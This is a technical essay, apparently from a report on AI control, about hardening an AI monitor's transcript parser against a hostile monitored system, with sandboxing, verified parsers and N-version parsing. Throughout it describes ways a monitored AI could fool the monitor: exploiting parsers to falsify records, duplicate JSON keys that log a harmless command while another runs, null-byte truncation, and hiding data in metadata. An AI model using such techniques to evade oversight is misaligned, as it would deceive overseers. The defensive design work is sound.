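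An attacker who controls a sandboxed library can still attack the program that uses it, through flaws in the sandbox runtime or through the values the library returns. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025), which notes that RLBox can also isolate XML parsers, therefore overstates the protection when it claims that bugs in the isolated libraries cannot compromise Firefox. In *The Road to Less Trusted Code*, Garfinkel, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe how they first tried to add checks on these values to Firefox by hand. Firefox's developers had assumed that its libraries were trustworthy, and the team repeatedly found places where a compromised library could still cause the browser to do something unsafe.

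RLBox addresses this problem by labeling every value from the library as tainted. The compiler rejects code that uses such a value unsafely before a validation function has checked it. The six libraries each needed between 2 and 14 of these functions, which averaged two to four lines. Isolating a library took a little over two days on average. The validation functions have to be correct, because a bug in one is often a security bug.

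Garfinkel and colleagues also warn that isolation isn't enough for components that have to be correct, such as a monitor's parser. A compromised parser can return false records from inside any sandbox. The Firefox work doesn't cover attacks such as Spectre, which exploit the processor's predictions about what a program will do next to read memory that should be out of reach. For a monitor, WebAssembly is therefore safer as a second barrier inside a separate worker process than as the only barrier between the parser and the decision stage's keys.

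### User-space kernels and small virtual machines

A stronger approach stops the worker from calling the host's kernel directly. Google's gVisor does this with a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles the worker's system calls itself. An attacker must first take over this program and can then attack the host's kernel only through the system calls that gVisor is allowed to make.

A small virtual machine gives the worker its own complete kernel. *SideKernel* (2026) describes and argues for such a sandbox for AI coding agents, in which the untrusted agent interacts with a reduced Linux kernel and cannot reach the host's. An attacker who controls the reduced kernel still has to break the host program that runs the virtual machine. Amazon's cloud service uses one such program, Firecracker, to separate its customers' code.

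Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured how much of the host machine each of five products exposes. One was a container, which gives programs a separate view of the machine but shares the host's kernel. They counted how many system calls each product's filter permits and how many distinct calls the product made while running a Python script that loads two data-analysis libraries. They also checked 14 kernel features that attackers have used in past exploits.

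| Product | Type | Calls the filter permits | Different calls observed | Risky features within reach (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 84 | 41 | 5 |
| E2B | Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | 55 | 13 | 7 |
| microsandbox | Small virtual machine (libkrun) | No filter | 25 | 11 |
| Daytona | Container | No filter | 62 | 11 |
| Arrakis | Small virtual machine (Cloud Hypervisor) | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 8 | 12 |

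Firecracker made the same 13 kinds of call for this script as for a trivial command, because the virtual machine's own kernel handled the extra work. But the three virtual machines differed widely. Arrakis made the fewest kinds of call but left the largest number of risky features within reach of the code inside it, partly because it exposed an interface for running further virtual machines. Code that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, and whether an exploit works depends partly on the version of the kernel inside the sandbox. Even so, the differences are large enough that a designer who specifies "a small virtual machine" also needs to name the product and its settings.

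Update speed varied even more. The developers of the underlying programs usually had a fix ready when they announced a flaw, but some products took more than 471 days to adopt new versions. E2B had not changed the default Firecracker version in its self-hosted edition for 399 days. None of the three virtual machines had continuous public fuzzing (automated testing with malformed input). Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that the absence of published vulnerabilities in libkrun reflects a lack of study and is not evidence of safety.

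The container had no system-call filter, so its poor result is weak evidence about how a well-filtered process would perform. A parser that only reads, writes and allocates memory could run with far fewer system calls than the 55 Firecracker needs, and it would then expose less of the host's kernel than any of the five products. Such a filter also adds little overhead and suits a small parser for one format. A worker that has to run a large Python program or several image decoders needs many more calls, and there a small virtual machine gives better protection. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not measure speed, but start-up times for fresh workers give a rough idea of the delay.

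### Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, does nearly the same job as an AI monitor. It opens untrusted files to determine whether they are malicious, so its engine contains parsers for many formats and an interpreter for scripts. For years the engine ran unsandboxed with the highest privileges on the machine.

In May 2017, Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, reported a memory-corruption flaw in the script interpreter. An attacker could take over the engine by getting it to scan a crafted file. Defender scanned new files automatically, so emailing the file as an attachment was enough, even if the recipient never opened it. Microsoft released a fix within days.

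As with Witty, the attack reached people through the product they relied on for protection. Defender's engine also had far more power over the machine than it needed to read a file. Microsoft later announced, in October 2018, that Defender could do its parsing in a sandbox, a separate process with low privileges, although users at first had to turn this on themselves or wait for a gradual release.

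### Apple's BlastDoor

In 2020, with iOS 14, Apple moved most of the parsing for iMessage into BlastDoor, a new sandboxed process designed for that single job. Samuel Groß of Project Zero spent about a week working out how BlastDoor worked and published the results in *A Look at iMessage in iOS 14* (2021).

A message passes through at least seven processes. The first receives it from Apple's servers, and the second decrypts it. A third, called imagent, directs the rest of the work and hands the undecoded message to BlastDoor almost immediately. BlastDoor decompresses it, decodes Apple's binary format, checks that each field has the right type, and parses any formatted text. It then returns a structured object with named fields, such as the text and the time.

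If the message has an attachment, another process downloads it. If the attachment is for a feature such as link previews, its data goes back to BlastDoor, which generates the preview. A separate process stores the finished message and notifies the user. Because each process has one job, Apple could give each a narrow set of rights, and only the receiving and downloading processes need network access.

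BlastDoor's rules come close to the set derived above. According to a comment in the sandbox profile, the aim is to make it "as close to compute-only as possible, while still remaining functional". The profile denies everything by default. It blocks outgoing network connections, almost all use of the file system, the creation of new code while the program runs, and all contact with hardware drivers, which Groß says have historically been a big source of vulnerabilities. BlastDoor could still contact five local services, mainly for logging and notifications.

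When Groß examined BlastDoor, Apple had written most of it in Swift, a language that prevents most memory corruption, but two parsers still relied on older code. The C library libxml handled XML, and an Objective-C component unpacked saved program objects, a format that had caused bugs before. Both parsers did, however, run inside the sandbox.

The system-call filter was also unfinished. The profile listed 55 permitted calls but only logged others instead of blocking them. According to a comment in the profile, Apple would enforce the list once it was complete. An attacker inside BlastDoor could therefore make any system call that the other rules allowed. In the same release, imagent appeared to report BlastDoor's crashes to Apple's servers, and the operating system waited longer before each restart, which slows repeated guessing.

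### FORCEDENTRY

A year later, an attack on iMessage that required no action from the victim avoided BlastDoor altogether. Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, recovered the exploit, known as FORCEDENTRY, from an attack on a Saudi activist. It came from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. Beer and Groß, who analysed it for Project Zero in 2021, called it one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had seen.

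The weakness was in an iMessage feature that made animated GIFs repeat endlessly. iMessage adjusted the images soon after they arrived, in a process called IMTranscoderAgent, which had a looser sandbox than BlastDoor. The code checked only that the file's name ended in ".gif" and then passed the file to a general image library, which detected the real format. Any sender could therefore reach more than 20 image decoders outside BlastDoor, including some for obscure formats. The attackers sent a PDF whose name ended in ".gif".

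A memory-corruption flaw in the decoder for JBIG2, an old format for compressing scanned pages, gave the attackers control. They still needed to work out the layout of the phone's memory, which attackers often do by sending several messages and watching the replies. FORCEDENTRY instead used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a simple computer inside the decoder, which searched the memory and did the necessary arithmetic during a single decompression pass. The exploit needed no reply, so a one-way link would not have prevented it.

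Apple fixed the flaw on 13 September 2021, and from iOS 15 it moved GIF decoding entirely into BlastDoor. The equivalent mistake for a monitor would be to parse transcripts in a strict sandbox while a program outside it makes thumbnails of the agent's screenshots or reads file headers to choose a storage folder. The supervisor should also treat the stated file type as untrusted, and allow each worker to load only the decoder for the format it expects.

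### BLASTPASS

In September 2023, Citizen Lab reported another NSO attack, BLASTPASS, on an employee of a civil society organisation based in Washington. The attackers sent an Apple Wallet pass as an attachment, containing a WebP image named as a PNG file. A flaw in the WebP decoder let the image corrupt memory.

*An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) presents evidence from crash logs and Beer's own tests that the image was parsed, and the attackers' code ran, inside the BlastDoor sandbox. Other researchers had suggested instead that the attackers used a Wallet pass to get the image parsed outside the sandbox. Later crash logs, however, strongly indicated a second path to the same decoder outside BlastDoor, in the Messages app itself. These logs came from phones targeted in November 2023, two months after Apple's fix.

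BLASTPASS does not show that an attack can succeed without replies, because the attackers had built the file for one phone and already knew the memory addresses of BlastDoor's code. Beer thinks they probably learned these through a separate flaw in HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices. A one-way link might have blocked that first step, as long as the addresses didn't leak some other way.

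The sandbox still made the attack harder. Code inside BlastDoor could not read the user's files directly, so the attackers needed another exploit to get out. Beer thinks this exploit was very likely in an encrypted part of the attack that he could not recover. But the sandbox profile he analyzed allowed contact with three graphics drivers, whereas the one Groß examined in 2021 had blocked all drivers. Apple may have added these exceptions when it moved image decoding into BlastDoor. A monitor's developers could face the same choice each time they add a file format, and a separate worker for images would keep such exceptions out of the text parser's sandbox.

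Beer concludes that putting a parser in its own process means an attacker needs a longer chain of exploits, but does not necessarily reduce the amount of code a first message can reach. For example, Apple had sandboxed the WebP decoder, but any sender could still reach it.

### One worker for 10,000 transcripts or a fresh one for each

BLASTPASS also shows that a captured parser can handle later messages if it keeps running. The attackers' code took over BlastDoor's connection to imagent and could process up to 100 requests while it waited for a message containing the key to the next part of the attack.

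If a monitor uses a single worker to parse 10,000 transcripts and the first contains an exploit, the attacker can falsify all 10,000 records. An exploit in a later transcript lets the attacker falsify only that record and the ones after it. Using a fresh worker for each transcript limits the damage to one record. Designers can also replace the worker after a fixed number of transcripts, which is then the most that one takeover can affect.

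The cost depends on how long a worker takes to start. The process sandboxes in the Firefox tests took about 2 milliseconds. A larger worker can start from a snapshot, a saved copy of a program's memory after it has loaded its libraries. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, measured this for containers that run code written by AI agents, with a fresh container for each request. They restored 50 snapshots of different sizes and found that the time in seconds was close to

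T = 0.32 + 0.0031 × S,

where S is the size of the snapshot in megabytes. A 32 MB snapshot, large enough in their tests for four common Python data libraries, therefore takes about 0.42 seconds.

| Transcripts per worker | Workers started | Total start-up time at 2 ms | Total start-up time at 0.42 s | Most transcripts one takeover can falsify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.002 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 10,000 |
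| 100 | 100 | 0.2 seconds | 42 seconds | 100 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20 seconds | 70 minutes | 1 |

These totals assume that the workers start one after another. If a monitor model takes three seconds to score each transcript, scoring all 10,000 takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. Fresh processes add less than 0.1% to that, and fresh containers add 14%. The supervisor can avoid most of the delay, even with containers, by starting the next worker while the model is still scoring the previous transcript. Containers would add proportionally much more time to a monitor that scores transcripts with simple rules, in a few milliseconds each. Such a monitor could use small processes or replace its workers less often.

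If a designer does reuse workers, each should handle transcripts from only one monitored system, so that a hostile system can't falsify the records of others. Firefox similarly shared one sandbox among images of the same type from the same website. It created a new sandbox for each audio or video file, but Narayan and colleagues found that doing this for every image used too many resources. A monitor can avoid this problem with screenshots by having one worker decode all the images in a transcript before the supervisor discards that worker.

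A monitor can restore a worker to a clean state instead of starting a new one. *Groundhog* (2022), a system for cloud services, holds back each new request until it has restored the process to a state with no data from earlier requests. The process has to signal when it has finished, but security doesn't depend on the signal being truthful. If a compromised process never sends the signal, it never receives another request. A monitor would also need a time limit so that such a worker couldn't block the queue. Restoring the process doesn't clear caches or databases outside it, so a worker that can write to one can still affect later transcripts.

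The supervisor should replace the worker on schedule, whether or not anything looks wrong, because cleaning up only after detecting an attack is much weaker. The method that uses memory protection keys can undo memory corruption in 3.5 microseconds, whereas restarting its test program with a 10 GB database took about two minutes. But the method acts only when the program detects the corruption, and an attack that exploits a logic flaw may not corrupt memory at all.

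Snapshots can weaken address randomisation. Workers restored from the same snapshot normally have their code and data at the same addresses, so an attacker who learns the layout of one knows the layout of the others. The supervisor can reduce this risk by regularly taking a new snapshot, always from a worker that has never read a transcript.

A monitored system with a working exploit can still attack fresh workers by putting the exploit in every transcript it sends. It needs a separate copy for each transcript, and each copy stays in the stored raw bytes, where a later run with a repaired parser can expose it.

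## Simple formats, memory-safe languages and verified parsers

A sandbox limits what a hijacked parser can reach, but it can't stop the parser from producing false records. The main alternative is to give the attacker fewer bugs to exploit by writing the parser in a memory-safe language, simplifying the format, or proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. These measures protect the records as well as the rest of the monitor.

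### The Rule of 2

Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* lets code that handles data from the Internet have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy input, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Input is untrustworthy if it comes from an untrustworthy source or has a non-trivial grammar, and hardly any real format has a trivial one. Unsafe languages are those that do not prevent memory corruption, such as C and C++. Privilege is relative, but a process with all the rights of the logged-in user already has high privilege.

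A monitor's input is always untrustworthy, so its code can have only one of the other two properties. A parser in C or C++ has to run with low privilege, in a sandbox like those described above. Code that handles the input with access to the monitor's credentials has to be in a memory-safe language such as Rust, Go or Python. Chromium's own parser for JSON, a common text format for structured data, is in Rust, so the developers allow it to read untrusted data at high privilege.

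A parser with an interface in a memory-safe language can itself be written in C or C++. Chromium's developers do not count one of Android's image-decoding interfaces as memory-safe, because it is a Java wrapper around C++ code. Many Python libraries for images and compression wrap C code in the same way, so a monitor written entirely in Python may still run C decoders in the process that holds its credentials.

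The rule mainly targets memory corruption, which as of March 2019 was the obvious cause of all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical bugs. It would not have prevented the logic flaws in Xinference and Langfuse, because both programs handled the input in memory-safe languages, which the rule allows at any privilege level. A monitor also needs protection against code that misreads input without corrupting memory.

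### Input as a formal language

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, addresses that problem. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) argue in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* that a program should treat its valid inputs as a formal language, a set of strings defined by an exact grammar. The parser first checks whether the whole input belongs to that language, and the program acts on the input only if it does.

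Much software instead does what *Secure Input Handling* (Poll, 2024) calls shotgun parsing. It checks part of the input, acts on that part, and passes the rest to other code that checks a little more. Malformed data can then get deep into the program before any code rejects it. The command checker in Mistral Vibe had a related flaw because it skipped syntax it could not handle. A parser that had to accept or reject the whole command would have rejected any command containing that syntax.

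LangSec researchers also recommend keeping the grammar weak. Computer scientists rank grammars by how powerful a machine is needed to recognise them. A regular grammar needs only a fixed amount of memory. A context-free grammar allows nesting to any depth, so the parser needs a stack to track which brackets are still open. The most general grammars need a general-purpose computer, and their parsers may run forever on invalid input. Sassaman and colleagues therefore recommend a parser strong enough for its language "but no stronger". Weaker grammars also make it easier to check that two parsers agree, because above a certain level no algorithm can decide in general whether two grammars define the same language.

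Poll recommends that developers write a clear, preferably formal description of valid input, generate the parser from that description, and keep parsing code separate from the code that uses the results. He notes that parser generators have existed since the early 1970s, yet programmers still write most parsers by hand.

### One transcript in two formats

Suppose an agent runs the shell command `ls /data`, which lists the files in a folder, and saves a zip archive containing a screenshot. A free-form JSON transcript might record this as follows, with the archive shortened:

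```
{"type": "tool_call", "tool": "shell",
 "arguments": "{\"command\": \"ls /data\"}",
 "attachments": ["UEsDBBQ..."]}
```

The "arguments" field is a string that contains more JSON, so the monitor has to run its JSON parser twice. It then needs a base64 decoder for the attachment, a zip library and an image decoder. The archive could contain another archive, and the format doesn't limit the nesting depth. JSON is also ambiguous in places. If the name "command" appears twice in one object, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last, so a monitor could record a different command from the one the agent ran.

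The alternative is a sequence of records with fixed fields. A simplified version of the earlier record schema, without images or source ranges, needs a 12-byte header: four bytes for the event number, one for the kind of event, two for the tool, one to show whether the text continues, and four for the length of the text. The text itself follows. The command `ls /data` is eight bytes long, so its record takes 20 bytes. To check a transcript, the parser does the following:

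1. It reads a 12-byte header and rejects the transcript if fewer bytes remain.
2. It checks that the event number is one higher than the last, and that the kind, tool and continuation fields hold permitted values.
3. It checks that the length is at most 65,536 and no greater than the number of bytes left.
4. It checks that the text is valid UTF-8 and moves to the next record.
5. It accepts the transcript only if the last record ends exactly where the transcript does.

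The monitor doesn't use any records until the parser has accepted all of them. The parser needs no stack, and a comparison catches a false length of four billion before the program reserves any memory.

LangSec's supporters might still object to the length field. Poll lists such fields as a bad pattern because they often lead to buffer overflows and a context-free grammar cannot describe them. The size limit removes the theoretical problem, since it makes the number of possible records finite, and a simple counter is enough to recognise them. A buffer overflow is still possible if a programmer forgets the third step.

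An end marker would avoid the length field, but it is worse for a monitor because the sender would have to escape any marker inside the text. If the sender made a mistake, the monitored system could forge a record by writing the marker. LangChain's failure to escape its special key was a flaw of this kind. With a length prefix, the parser never searches the text for structure.

The new format has no place for nested data, so the software that runs the agent has to unpack the archive and send its contents as separate records, or mark it as unparsed. The inner JSON can stay as plain text, because a monitor model can read it without a parser. Poll points out that data does no damage while a program passes it around uninterpreted. A monitor that applies fixed rules to shell commands eventually has to parse them, and should do so in a confined worker.

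### Transforming data and then checking it

Designers who cannot choose the original format can convert it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a pattern for importing structured data from untrusted sources. One component transforms the data into a simple intermediate format, and a second component verifies the result. Software on the receiving side can then convert the data back. An attacker may take over the transformer, which has to parse the complex original. The verifier handles only the simple format, so it can be much smaller.

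*pySISL*, a Python library for Oakdoor data diodes, documents SISL, a format designed for this pattern. Each value has a declared type, as in `{tool: !str "shell", count: !int "3"}`, and the grammar has only 23 rules. The diodes can check the syntax in hardware, and software can then check the fields against a schema. The diodes can also scramble a file that fails the check, making it inert so that staff can store it and inspect it later. SISL allows values to be nested to any depth, so a monitor that used it would need a depth limit.

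Other sources also describe this kind of conversion. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a supplier's brochure, adds that the process should handle embedded data recursively. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), rates conversion as more secure than sanitisation, which removes the dangerous parts of a file and leaves the rest unchanged. Chromium's developers call it "normalisation" when a low-privilege process converts a PNG image to plain pixels before a more privileged process reads it.

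According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the NCSC will gradually replace its original import and export patterns with new ones, which treat the transfer as a pipeline of functions that build confidence in the data. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) is meant for organisations whose attackers can develop or obtain exploits for unknown flaws and chain several attacks together. Designers of AI control make much the same assumption about a capable monitored system.

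In the design with a separate worker, the worker already acts as the transformer, and the decision stage verifies its output. A designer with a one-way link could instead put the transformer on the sending side and a hardware verifier on the receiving side, so that the monitor never parses complex data. The monitor would then need another way to get the original transcript, such as a scrambled copy, because otherwise the evidence would stay on the monitored system's side. A compromised transformer, like a compromised worker, could still send false records in the correct format.

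### Google's results with Rust

In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, a memory-safe language. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. Memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025, the first year the share was that low.

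The Rust rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single flaw, and researchers have had many more years to search the C and C++ code. But even if Google had missed 99 more flaws in the Rust code, the rate would be 20 per million lines, still 50 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The figures come from Google, which has invested heavily in Rust, and they do not cover logic flaws.

The one flaw is relevant to monitors because it was in an image decoder, CrabbyAVIF. It was in a block of code marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers switch off some of its safety checks. Such blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. The flaw allowed input to overrun a buffer, but Google fixed it before any public release. Even if it had shipped, it would have been unexploitable, because Android's memory allocator, Scudo, places inaccessible guard pages around large allocations. An overrun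 hits a guard page and crashes the program. Vander Stoep adds that the crash reports did not clearly show that an overflow had occurred, which slowed Google's response.

Rust also seems to reduce ordinary mistakes. Google's developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. A team building a new monitor would probably lose little by choosing Rust. The FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS exploits both depended on memory corruption in image decoders, so memory-safe decoders would have closed both entry points.

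### What EverParse proves

Formal verification goes further than a safe language, because it can show that a parser accepts the right inputs. Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022), in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, describe EverParse3D, a Microsoft tool that generates verified parsers in C. It belongs to a larger project called EverParse. A programmer describes the format in a notation similar to C's. In that notation, the record from the worked example would look roughly like this, for a monitor that knows 40 tools:

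```
typedef struct _Event {
  UINT32 number;
  UINT8  kind      { kind <= 6 };
  UINT16 tool      { tool <= 40 };
  UINT8  continues { continues <= 1 };
  UINT32 length    { length <= 65536 };
  UINT8  text[:byte-size length];
} Event;
```

The conditions in braces restrict the permitted values, and the last field takes its size from the length before it. EverParse3D translates such a description into F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them, and then produces C code. This definition leaves out the example's checks that event numbers rise by one and that the text is valid UTF-8.

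The proofs show that the generated code never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, that its arithmetic never overflows, that it accepts only inputs that match the description, and that it never fetches the same data twice. The last property matters when an attacker can change a message in shared memory after the parser has checked it. Swamy and colleagues stress that memory safety alone would not ensure correct parsing.

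By 2022 Microsoft had used these parsers in the Windows kernel for a year, mainly in the networking part of Hyper-V, its virtual machine software. The parsers replaced handwritten code for nearly 100 message types in four protocols. The Hyper-V parsers are in a similar position to a monitor's ingestion stage, because they process messages that a hostile virtual machine can send to the more privileged system that hosts it.

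Most of these messages had no nesting. In *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025) extend the method to CBOR, a binary format for nested data similar to JSON. Their parser, EverCBOR, uses constant stack space, so a sender cannot exhaust the stack by nesting data deeply. It is available in C and safe Rust, and they found its speed and memory use competitive with common unverified libraries.

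They also prove that the strict form of CBOR is non-malleable, which means that each value has only one representation in bytes. If p is the parser, b₁ and b₂ are inputs, v is a value and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of bytes read, then

p(b₁) = (v, n₁) and p(b₂) = (v, n₂)

together imply that n₁ = n₂ and that the two inputs have the same first n₁ bytes. JSON lacks this property because a sender can add spaces without changing the value. In a non-malleable format, the monitored system cannot hide a message in such choices, and two records with the same content always have the same hash.

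### Flaws that a better parser leaves in place

A proof shows that the code matches its specification, which people still write by hand. Swamy and colleagues' programmers worked from published standards or old code, either of which can be misread. If an update gives an agent a new way to run commands, and the specification classes those events as visible output, a verified parser would mislabel every such command. A companion tool, EverCDDL, can detect ambiguity in descriptions of CBOR data, although an unambiguous description can still be wrong. Ramananandro and colleagues adapted the definitions in two standards, for signed objects and for secure start-up, so that the tool could prove them unambiguous.

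The proofs also do not fully cover the code around the parser. EverParse3D lets programmers attach small actions that copy parsed values into other structures. The tool proves that these actions are memory-safe but not that they copy the right value to the right place. The larger programs that use the parsers are ordinary C or C++.

Logic flaws can also appear after parsing. Poll cites attacks that use a database's ability to run any query it receives. Correct parsing does not stop them, because the dangerous text is valid input. Chromium's developers similarly warn that a file path can be safe to parse and still point outside the intended folder, which was the problem with Fluent Bit's output files.

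Valid or simple-looking input can also use enormous resources. Poll gives the example of the search pattern `(a|a)+b`, which matches a run of the letter "a" followed by "b". The pattern has two identical ways to match each "a", so some search programs try 2ⁿ combinations on a string of n letters with no "b" at the end, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 letters. A memory-safe language does not prevent this, so the monitor still needs time limits. It also needs a policy for what happens when a parser stops, because Rust turns many would-be memory errors into crashes.

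Rich content is the hardest case, because simplifying it can destroy evidence. Converting a screenshot to pixels keeps what a person would see but discards the image's metadata, where an agent could hide stolen data. Converting a PDF to text loses its pictures, layout and scripts. The monitor therefore needs to keep the original and sometimes analyse it with a full decoder. EverParse's main uses so far are network messages and CBOR objects, so the better option for images is a decoder written in Rust. Google has replaced Chromium's PNG parser with a Rust one.

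### Whether a verified parser still needs a sandbox

A sandbox is meant to contain a parser that an attacker has taken over. The argument against using one is that an attacker has no obvious way to take over a parser if a proof rules out memory corruption and the parser has no features that run code. Microsoft runs EverParse's parsers inside the Windows kernel without a sandbox, and Chromium's rule lets a Rust parser run at high privilege without any proof. Leaving out the sandbox also removes code that could have flaws of its own, such as the critical bugs found in Wasmtime.

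This argument fails for an ingestion stage as a whole because the proof covers too little of the code. A transcript usually also passes through a network server, a decompressor and perhaps an image decoder, and a flaw in any of them can give an attacker control of the process it shares with the verified parser. The proof also depends on the tools that check it and the compiler that turns the generated C into machine code. Vander Stoep, whose figures make the best case for safer code, still considers hardware and software safety mechanisms critical as additional layers, and Scudo's effect on the CrabbyAVIF flaw supports his view.

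Removing the sandbox would also save little, since a process sandbox starts quickly and enforces memory and time limits that the parser needs anyway. The sandbox is worth keeping to protect the code that the proof doesn't cover, because an attacker may search the whole ingestion stage for one weak component.

The argument is much stronger for the code that reads the worker's output. The decision stage has to parse the worker's records in a process that holds credentials, so it cannot give up its privileges. That parser handles only fixed records of limited size, which suits EverParse's notation well. A designer can reasonably run it in that process without another sandbox.

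## Running several parsers and comparing their results

Few formats have a verified parser, and a verified parser can still receive false input from a decompressor that an attacker has taken over. N-version parsing can expose false records by running N separately written parsers on the same input and comparing the results. An attacker can get a false record past this comparison only by making every parser return it.

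### The cross-check algorithm

The design extends the isolated worker described earlier, with N workers in place of one:

1. The supervisor saves the raw bytes and gives each worker an identical copy. Each worker runs a different parser in its own sandbox and cannot read or change what the others produce.
2. Each worker parses its copy and converts the result into the monitor's typed records.
3. A small program called the comparator collects the answers until a time limit expires. It treats a crash, a refusal or a missing answer as a disagreement.
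4. The comparator checks the records byte by byte. If all N match, it accepts the transcript and passes one copy to the decision stage. Otherwise it quarantines the transcript and raises an alarm.

Each worker must start from the raw bytes and unpack its own copy of the transcript, with a different library where possible. If a single decompressor unpacks the transcript for all of them, a flaw in it gives every parser the same false input, and their records will match despite the error.

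The conversion to typed records has to remove harmless differences without removing real ones. *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers* (Möller, Weißberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of `{"a":1, "\u0062":2}` and `{"b":2, "\u0061":1}`. These JSON objects mean the same thing, but they list their fields in a different order and each writes a different letter as a numeric code, so comparing the text directly would raise a false alarm.

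Conversion can also erase differences that the comparison should catch. The parser cJSON shortens the string `"Visible\u0000Hidden"` to `"Visible"` because it treats the null character as the end. Other parsers keep the whole string, so a comparison would reveal the problem. But if every worker's conversion code also stopped at the null character, the records would match and the hidden text would be missing from all of them. Each worker also needs its own conversion code, because a bug in a shared function would produce the same false record N times.

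Möller and colleagues compared parsers through their JSON output, so they also needed a JSON parser to bring the outputs into a common form. Any defect in that parser would have distorted the comparison. They call this a "chicken-or-the-egg problem" and reduced it by having three parsers vote. A monitor can avoid the problem if its records allow only one encoding of each value. To do this, the earlier schema would need a fixed rule for where to split long texts, such as after the last complete character within 64 KiB. Otherwise, two correct parsers could split the same text differently.

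The comparison must also cover the records' contents. Kallus and Smith (2023) note that earlier tools for finding parser differentials checked only programs' exit codes, which usually show little more than whether a parser accepted the input. When they also compared the output of Python's URL parsers, they found many bugs, including some in Python's standard library.

### A duplicate key in a tool call

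Suppose a transcript contains this event:

```
{"type": "tool_call", "tool": "shell",
 "arguments": {"command": "ls /data", "command": "cat /keys"}}
```

The name "command" appears twice. The current JSON standard says only that names within an object "SHOULD be unique", so a parser can't reject the event as a breach of the grammar. Parser A keeps the first value and parser B keeps the last. Their workers convert the results into the simplified record with a 12-byte header:

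| Field | Size | Parser A | Parser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event number | 4 bytes | 17 | 17 |
| Kind | 1 byte | 1 (tool call) | 1 (tool call) |
| Tool | 2 bytes | 3 (shell) | 3 (shell) |
| Continues | 1 byte | 0 | 0 |
| Length of text | 4 bytes | 8 | 9 |
| Text | 8 or 9 bytes | `ls /data` | `cat /keys` |

The first eight bytes match, but the lengths differ, so the comparator quarantines the transcript. A monitor that used only parser A would have recorded a harmless directory listing. If the shell tool used parser B, it would have displayed the keys.

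The database CouchDB had a flaw of this kind. According to Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), the database used one JSON parser written in Erlang and another written in JavaScript. A new user's record could list the user's roles twice. CouchDB used the second list to decide whether to allow the record and the first to decide what the user could do afterwards, so an ordinary user could become an administrator. The developers fixed the flaw by making the Erlang parser keep the last value, as the JavaScript parser already did.

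The comparator can detect that parsers A and B disagree, but it can't determine which command ran. That depends on the parser inside the shell tool, so one of the monitor's N parsers should be the same as the tool's. Sassaman and colleagues describe a similar choice in Dejector, a program that checks database queries before they run. It uses PostgreSQL's own grammar, which prevents Dejector and the database from parsing a query differently but ties Dejector to a particular version of the database's parser.

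### How common parser differentials are

Menon and Woods (2023) observe in *Corpus-wide Analysis of Parser Behaviors via a Format Analysis Workbench* that a format with many parsers tends to have many interpretations. In the largest study of this problem for zip archives, *My ZIP isn’t your ZIP*, You, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a tool that generates unusual archives and used it to compare 50 parsers in 19 programming languages. They found 14 types of ambiguity, 10 of them new.

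Fifty parsers form 1,225 pairs, and at least one type of ambiguity affected 1,221 of them (99.7%). According to the repository for the study's tool, *ZipDiff*, the study received the conference's "Results Reproduced" badge.

Yufan You and colleagues used these differences to get files past email security gateways and to change the contents of signed Java archives without invalidating the signature. Inspect's .eval logs are also zip archives, so a monitor and a human reviewer using different software could in principle read different transcripts from the same file.

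JSON is simpler, but its parsers also disagree. Möller and colleagues tested 22 of them for 24 hours and collected 29,266 valid inputs that at least two parsers read differently. Of the 231 possible pairs of parsers, 202 showed differences. Parsers written in the same programming language were no more compatible than parsers written in different ones. Eight parsers, written in C, C++ and Java, showed no differences in output from one another. However, the count appears to leave out inputs that one parser rejects and another accepts, because two of these eight, jansson and jsmn, disagree on strings with an escaped null character, which jansson rejects and jsmn accepts.

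Some of the differences were serious. When a field's name ended in a full stop and its value was an object, the parser frozen moved that object's contents into the surrounding object, so `{"key.": {"admin": true}}` became `{"admin": true}`. Comparing frozen's output with that of almost any other parser would reveal this logic flaw.

These figures describe what a deliberate search can find, so they don't show how often ordinary transcripts cause a disagreement. That rate determines the number of false alarms. Harrand, Durieux and colleagues come closer to measuring it in *The Behavioral Diversity of Java JSON Libraries* (2021), although many of their test files were also built to cover awkward cases. They ran 20 libraries on 473 files. On the 206 well-formed files, 17 of the libraries followed the standard more than 80% of the time, and the differences mostly involved cases such as very large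 numbers and duplicate keys. On the 267 malformed files, all 20 libraries behaved the same way on only two (0.75%).

The software around the agent writes the transcripts and can follow the standard strictly, so a monitor should receive few malformed ones. The remaining false alarms would come from legitimate differences between parsers. Gson, for example, drops fields whose value is null and turns whole numbers into decimals. *Large Language Models Based JSON Parser Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2024) found such differences common enough to need a sampling method that separates them from real bugs. A fixed binary format like the one in the example would avoid most of these differences, because it has no null values, optional fields or alternative ways to write a number.

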